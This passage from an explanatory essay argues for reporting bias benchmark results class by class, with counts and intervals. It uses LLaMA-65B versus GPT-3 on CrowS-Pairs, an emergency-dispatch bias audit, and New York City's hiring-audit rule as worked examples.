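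Harper and colleagues also reject using one measure for every purpose, and they warn that relying on a single measure can mean accepting its moral assumptions without noticing. Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* how easily someone can selectively report the measure that best supports a conclusion they have already chosen. A developer with several defensible averages could do the same.

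One argument for a single score is that people who have to choose a model need some way to rank the candidates. Nadeem and colleagues introduced ICAT as a simple estimate for comparing models, while acknowledging that the right criteria often depend on the task. Jigsaw had the same need in its contest, which more than 3,000 teams entered, according to slides published by Data Council. No judge could have ranked them by reading 27 group results for each. The contest therefore used a single number, although Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, warned against relying on one that same year.

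Unless one model is better in every class, choosing between models means deciding which classes matter more, even if nobody publishes an average or writes down the weights. If the other eight classes count equally, someone who picks LLaMA-65B over GPT-3 because it seems less biased on CrowS-Pairs is giving race at least 22% of the weight, twice its share in a macro average. That choice may be reasonable, but other people can question it only if they know the weights.

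## How should averaged bias scores be reported when models are compared?

A report that compares averaged bias scores should let readers recalculate the ranking with other weights and judge whether the gap between the models could be due to chance. An overall score alone allows neither. Eight elements are enough for both:

1. Give the class score, the number of items and the number of scored answers for every class. Readers need the class sizes to calculate a micro average. On benchmarks like BBQ, where a model can decline to answer, they also need the number of scored answers.
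2. Write out the formula behind the overall score. The word "macro" is not enough, because researchers have used it for averages over target terms as well as over classes.
3. Report both averages. The second one costs a single extra row, and a gap between the two is a sign that bias differs between the large and small classes.
4. Give an interval for every class score and every average. Without intervals, a ten-point gap on 60 items looks as solid as a ten-point gap on 516.
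5. Use the same average for every model, and recalculate any overall score copied from another paper. GLM-130B's reported lead over GPT-3 was only a third of its real size, apparently because the table mixed two averages.
6. Compare the models item by item on the items they share. This usually gives a smaller standard error than treating their scores as unrelated.
7. State whether the ranking survives a change of weights.
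8. Choose the main average before seeing any results, along with the treatment of refusals and any minimum class size.

### Testing a ranking

For the item-by-item comparison, an evaluator needs only two counts per class. Let d_A be the number of items on which only model A chose the stereotype, and d_B the number on which only model B did. In a class with n items,

difference = (d_A − d_B) / n

standard error = √( d_A + d_B − (d_A − d_B)² / n ) / n

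Readers with both counts for every class can then calculate the standard error of the gap under any weights. For example, LLaMA-65B preferred the stereotype on 40 fewer CrowS-Pairs race pairs than GPT-3. That gap would be about 2.6 standard errors if the models' choices were unrelated, but four if, say, LLaMA alone chose the stereotype on 32 pairs and GPT-3 alone on 72.

If one model scores lower than another in every class, their ranking stays the same whatever the weights. Otherwise, researchers can report how much the weights would have to change to alter the order.

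Another summary is the share of all possible class weightings that favor each model. If every set of nine class weights is equally likely, GPT-3 has a lower CrowS-Pairs average than LLaMA-65B in 73% of them. This is not the probability that GPT-3 is less biased, because it does not account for random error and includes weightings that nobody would choose.

Choosing the average in advance matters because a developer who can report either one has two chances to make their model look less biased. Suppose two models are equally biased in every CrowS-Pairs class, so that only chance separates their scores. The gap between their micro averages and the gap between their macro averages then have a correlation r of about 0.80. If the gaps are normally distributed, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(r) / π, which here is about 20%. A developer who picked the more flattering average afterward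 would therefore appear to have the less biased model in 60% of such comparisons instead of 50%. Freedom to merge classes or drop small ones would raise that figure further.

### LLaMA-65B and GPT-3 as a model report

Touvron and colleagues published class scores for both models but no class sizes or intervals. The table below adds the class sizes from Nangia and colleagues. Every pair yields a preference, so the number of scored answers equals the number of pairs.

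Parentheses show 95% intervals, and those for the classes are Wilson intervals. A negative difference means LLaMA-65B scored lower. The margins in the last column were calculated as if the models' choices were independent, because the counts needed for a paired comparison are not public.

| Class | Pairs | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race / color | 516 | 57.0 (53–61) | 64.7 (61–69) | −7.8 ± 5.9 |
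| Gender | 262 | 70.6 (65–76) | 62.6 (57–68) | +8.0 ± 8.0 |
| Socioeconomic status | 172 | 71.5 (64–78) | 73.8 (67–80) | −2.3 ± 9.4 |
| Nationality | 159 | 64.2 (56–71) | 61.6 (54–69) | +2.5 ± 10.6 |
| Religion | 105 | 79.0 (70–86) | 73.3 (64–81) | +5.7 ± 11.5 |
| Age | 87 | 70.1 (60–79) | 64.4 (54–74) | +5.7 ± 13.9 |
| Sexual orientation | 84 | 81.0 (71–88) | 76.2 (66–84) | +4.8 ± 12.4 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 77.8 (66–86) | 74.6 (63–84) | +3.2 ± 14.9 |
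| Disability | 60 | 66.7 (54–77) | 76.7 (65–86) | −10.0 ± 16.0 |
| Micro average (percentage of all pairs) | 1,508 | 66.6 (64–69) | 67.2 (65–70) | −0.5 ± 3.3 |
| Macro average (mean of the nine class scores) | 1,508 | 70.9 (68–74) | 69.8 (67–73) | +1.1 ± 3.9 |

Neither model is clearly less biased, since LLaMA-65B has the lower micro average and GPT-3 the lower macro average, and both gaps are well within the margin of error. As the weights shift from class size to equal, GPT-3's average falls below LLaMA-65B's about a third of the way. LLaMA-65B's lower score on race is the only class difference that clearly exceeds its margin of error, but after a correction for nine comparisons it too could be due to chance.

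Nobody can choose the main average in advance for a comparison whose results are already public, so this report cannot include the eighth element and therefore does not name a winner.

Intervals would also have tempered a remark in the original paper by Touvron and colleagues, who described LLaMA as particularly biased on religion. LLaMA scored about ten points higher than OPT-175B in that class, but the gap comes from 11 of 105 pairs and has a margin of error of about 12 points.

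### Evidence that overall scores hide differences between classes

An overall score can hide important differences even when every class is the same size. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on simulated emergency calls. Each model read a transcript and chose one of five priority levels, from no police response (1) to an immediate specialized response (5).

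The calls came in pairs that differed in a single cue. For religion, one version included a Muslim name or Islamic dress and the other did not. For race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. For gender, one version had a man and the other a woman. The bias score is a magnitude score, the average size of the change in priority level regardless of direction.

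Each class had five pairs of calls, so the micro and macro averages are identical. The table shows four of the eleven models.

| Model | Overall | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 7B | 0.167 | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

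Claude has a higher overall score than UI-TARS, but UI-TARS's score on race is two and a half times Claude's. Claude would look less biased than UI-TARS if race had more than about 55% of the weight and the other two classes shared the rest equally.

The overall scores for English and Mandarin were also nearly equal (0.133 and 0.128), even though the gender score was about twice as high in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079) and the race score was about twice as high in English (0.109 against 0.055).

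The profiles of individual models are less certain, because each class score comes from only five scenarios. In one of them, a man with a backpack loiters near a monument. When the man appeared to be Muslim, Claude rated the call 1.7 priority levels lower in English and 2.0 lower in Mandarin. That scenario accounts for about 85% of Claude's religion score and 55% of its overall score. Guey and colleagues ran each version 30 times with different opening and closing phrases, but repeating a scenario gives little evidence of how a model would handle other calls. A report should therefore give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of answers.

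*Insights from a Disaggregated Analysis of Kinds of Biases* (Ivetta, Maina and Benotti, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on a version of CrowS-Pairs adapted to nine languages and cultures. Both models preferred stereotypes overall in most languages, but the averages hid large differences between classes. In most cultures, bias was strongest on sexual orientation and disability. Other biases were more local, such as age in Chinese and socioeconomic status in Argentinian Spanish.

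Race, gender and nationality had some of the lowest average biases. According to the class sizes that Ivetta and colleagues list, these three classes have 61% of the 14,207 pairs, while sexual orientation and disability have less than 10%. A micro average would therefore probably make both models look less biased than a macro average would.

Some of the variation between languages is probably random error, though. If the 560 disability pairs are spread evenly across languages, each language has about 62, and a score near 50 has a standard error of more than six points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so readers cannot easily tell a local stereotype from a chance result.

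### What guidance and law require

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues recommended this kind of breakdown in 2019, when they proposed model cards, which are short documents that describe a released model. They asked developers to report results by group and by combination of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. Later research on disaggregated evaluation, such as the SureMap method, has tried to improve estimates for small groups. Model cards are voluntary, however, and developers can still publish only an overall score, as Anthropic did for BBQ in its September 2026 system card.

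New York City has a binding rule for hiring software. Under its Local Law 144 of 2021, employers may use an automated hiring tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and the results are public. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main measure:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

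For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The auditor must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

The published summary must include the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for each category. It must also give the number of people left out of the audit because their sex or race was unknown, much as a bias report should give the number of unscored answers. The rule does not require an overall score or intervals.

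An error in the rule's own example shows why the required counts are useful. In the table for race and ethnicity, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table that combines race and sex, it selects 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, or 172 of 395 in total. These numbers match the example's totals by sex and would lower the ratio to 0.84. The ratios alone show that the two tables conflict, but readers need the counts to see which table fits the totals and to calculate the correct ratio.

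New York's calculation follows the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), sets out the guidelines' "four-fifths rule", under which federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant.

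When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines allow agencies to consider evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. New York's rule similarly allows employers to use test data if they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, although it does not define that phrase.

The federal guidelines also allow aggregation that can hide bias. If a hiring process as a whole has no adverse impact, agencies usually do not examine its separate steps. A test that disadvantages one group could then go unexamined because a later interview favors that group, just as opposite biases can cancel in a signed average.

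The guidelines may soon disappear. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), then removed references to them from its regulations.

According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC planned to finish rescinding its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Title VII would not change, so people could still sue over hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a group. New York's rule would also remain because it is a city regulation, but its race and sex categories come from an annual federal report on employers' workforces. The Trump administration wants to end that report too, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*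 (2026).

### Should small classes be left out?

Leaving out a small class avoids a noisy score but gives the class zero weight in the average. As a compromise, New York's rule allows an auditor to omit the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's rate and number of applicants.

The rule's example shows why neither option is entirely satisfactory. In the combined table, only the impact ratio for Native American women, 0.79, is below four-fifths. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so an auditor could omit their ratio, and with it the only apparent sign of a problem. But the tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%. Publishing the ratio with that interval would show both the possible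 problem and how little evidence there is for it.

A threshold of 2% is also a poor guide to reliability, because random error depends on the number of people or items, not on their share of the data. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a category of four is above the threshold. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median, which ties for the highest rate, 75%. If the fourth had too, the top rate would have been 100%, and the ratios of all the other categories would have fallen by a quarter.

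Bias benchmarks would have the same problem. BBQ's 864 questions on sexual orientation are only 1.5% of its total when the combined classes are included, so a 2% rule would let an evaluator exclude them. Under the same rule, the evaluator would have to keep the 60 disability pairs in CrowS-Pairs, which are 4% of that benchmark.

A minimum number of scored answers makes more sense than a minimum share, but an evaluator who sets the minimum after seeing the results could still influence the comparison. The next table shows how GPT-3's lead over LLaMA-65B changes when the macro average leaves out small classes.

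| Classes in the macro average | GPT-3's lead |
|---|---|
| All nine | 1.1 points |
| All except disability | 2.5 points |
| The five with at least 96 pairs | 1.2 points |
| The four with at least 150 pairs | 0.1 points |

A class needs about 96 items for an interval of ±10 points, so the third row has a statistical justification. The second row favors GPT-3, and someone who wanted that result could choose it for that reason.

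Small classes should usually stay in the table with their wide intervals, so that readers can decide how much weight to give scores they couldn't reconstruct if the evaluator left them out. If the evaluation plan excludes small classes from the main average, the report should also give the average with them included. A class with almost no scored answers should still have a row with its counts, even if a percentage would be meaningless.

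When a class matters to the decision, the best solution is to get more data, as the federal guidelines suggest. An evaluator can write new items or use another benchmark that covers the same class. The second benchmark's score should stay separate, since two benchmarks can use the same label for different groups and stereotypes.

### When readers want one number

Few people will study a table with eleven rows, and headlines and leaderboards have room for only one number. The full table can go in an appendix or a data file, provided that the headline names the average and does not claim more than the table supports. For LLaMA-65B and GPT-3, the short version could be:

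> CrowS-Pairs micro average: 66.6 for LLaMA-65B and 67.2 for GPT-3. No clear difference (margin ±3.3), and the order reverses with equal class weights.

This is longer than the original claim that LLaMA "compares slightly favorably", but it still fits in a caption. A simpler claim is justified when one model scores lower in every class and its lead exceeds the margin of error.

Even if most readers skip the table, reviewers can use it to check the average, companies can apply weights that suit their product, and later researchers can compare their own models correctly. The mismatch in the GLM-130B paper was discovered only because the paper included the class scores.

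Some people will still copy the headline number without its context. Naming the average in the row label, as in "CrowS-Pairs micro average", makes that less harmful because people are more likely to copy the name with the number. Rounding to whole points also removes some false precision. LLaMA-65B and GPT-3 then both have a micro average of 67, although their macro averages still differ, at 71 for LLaMA-65B and 70 for GPT-3.
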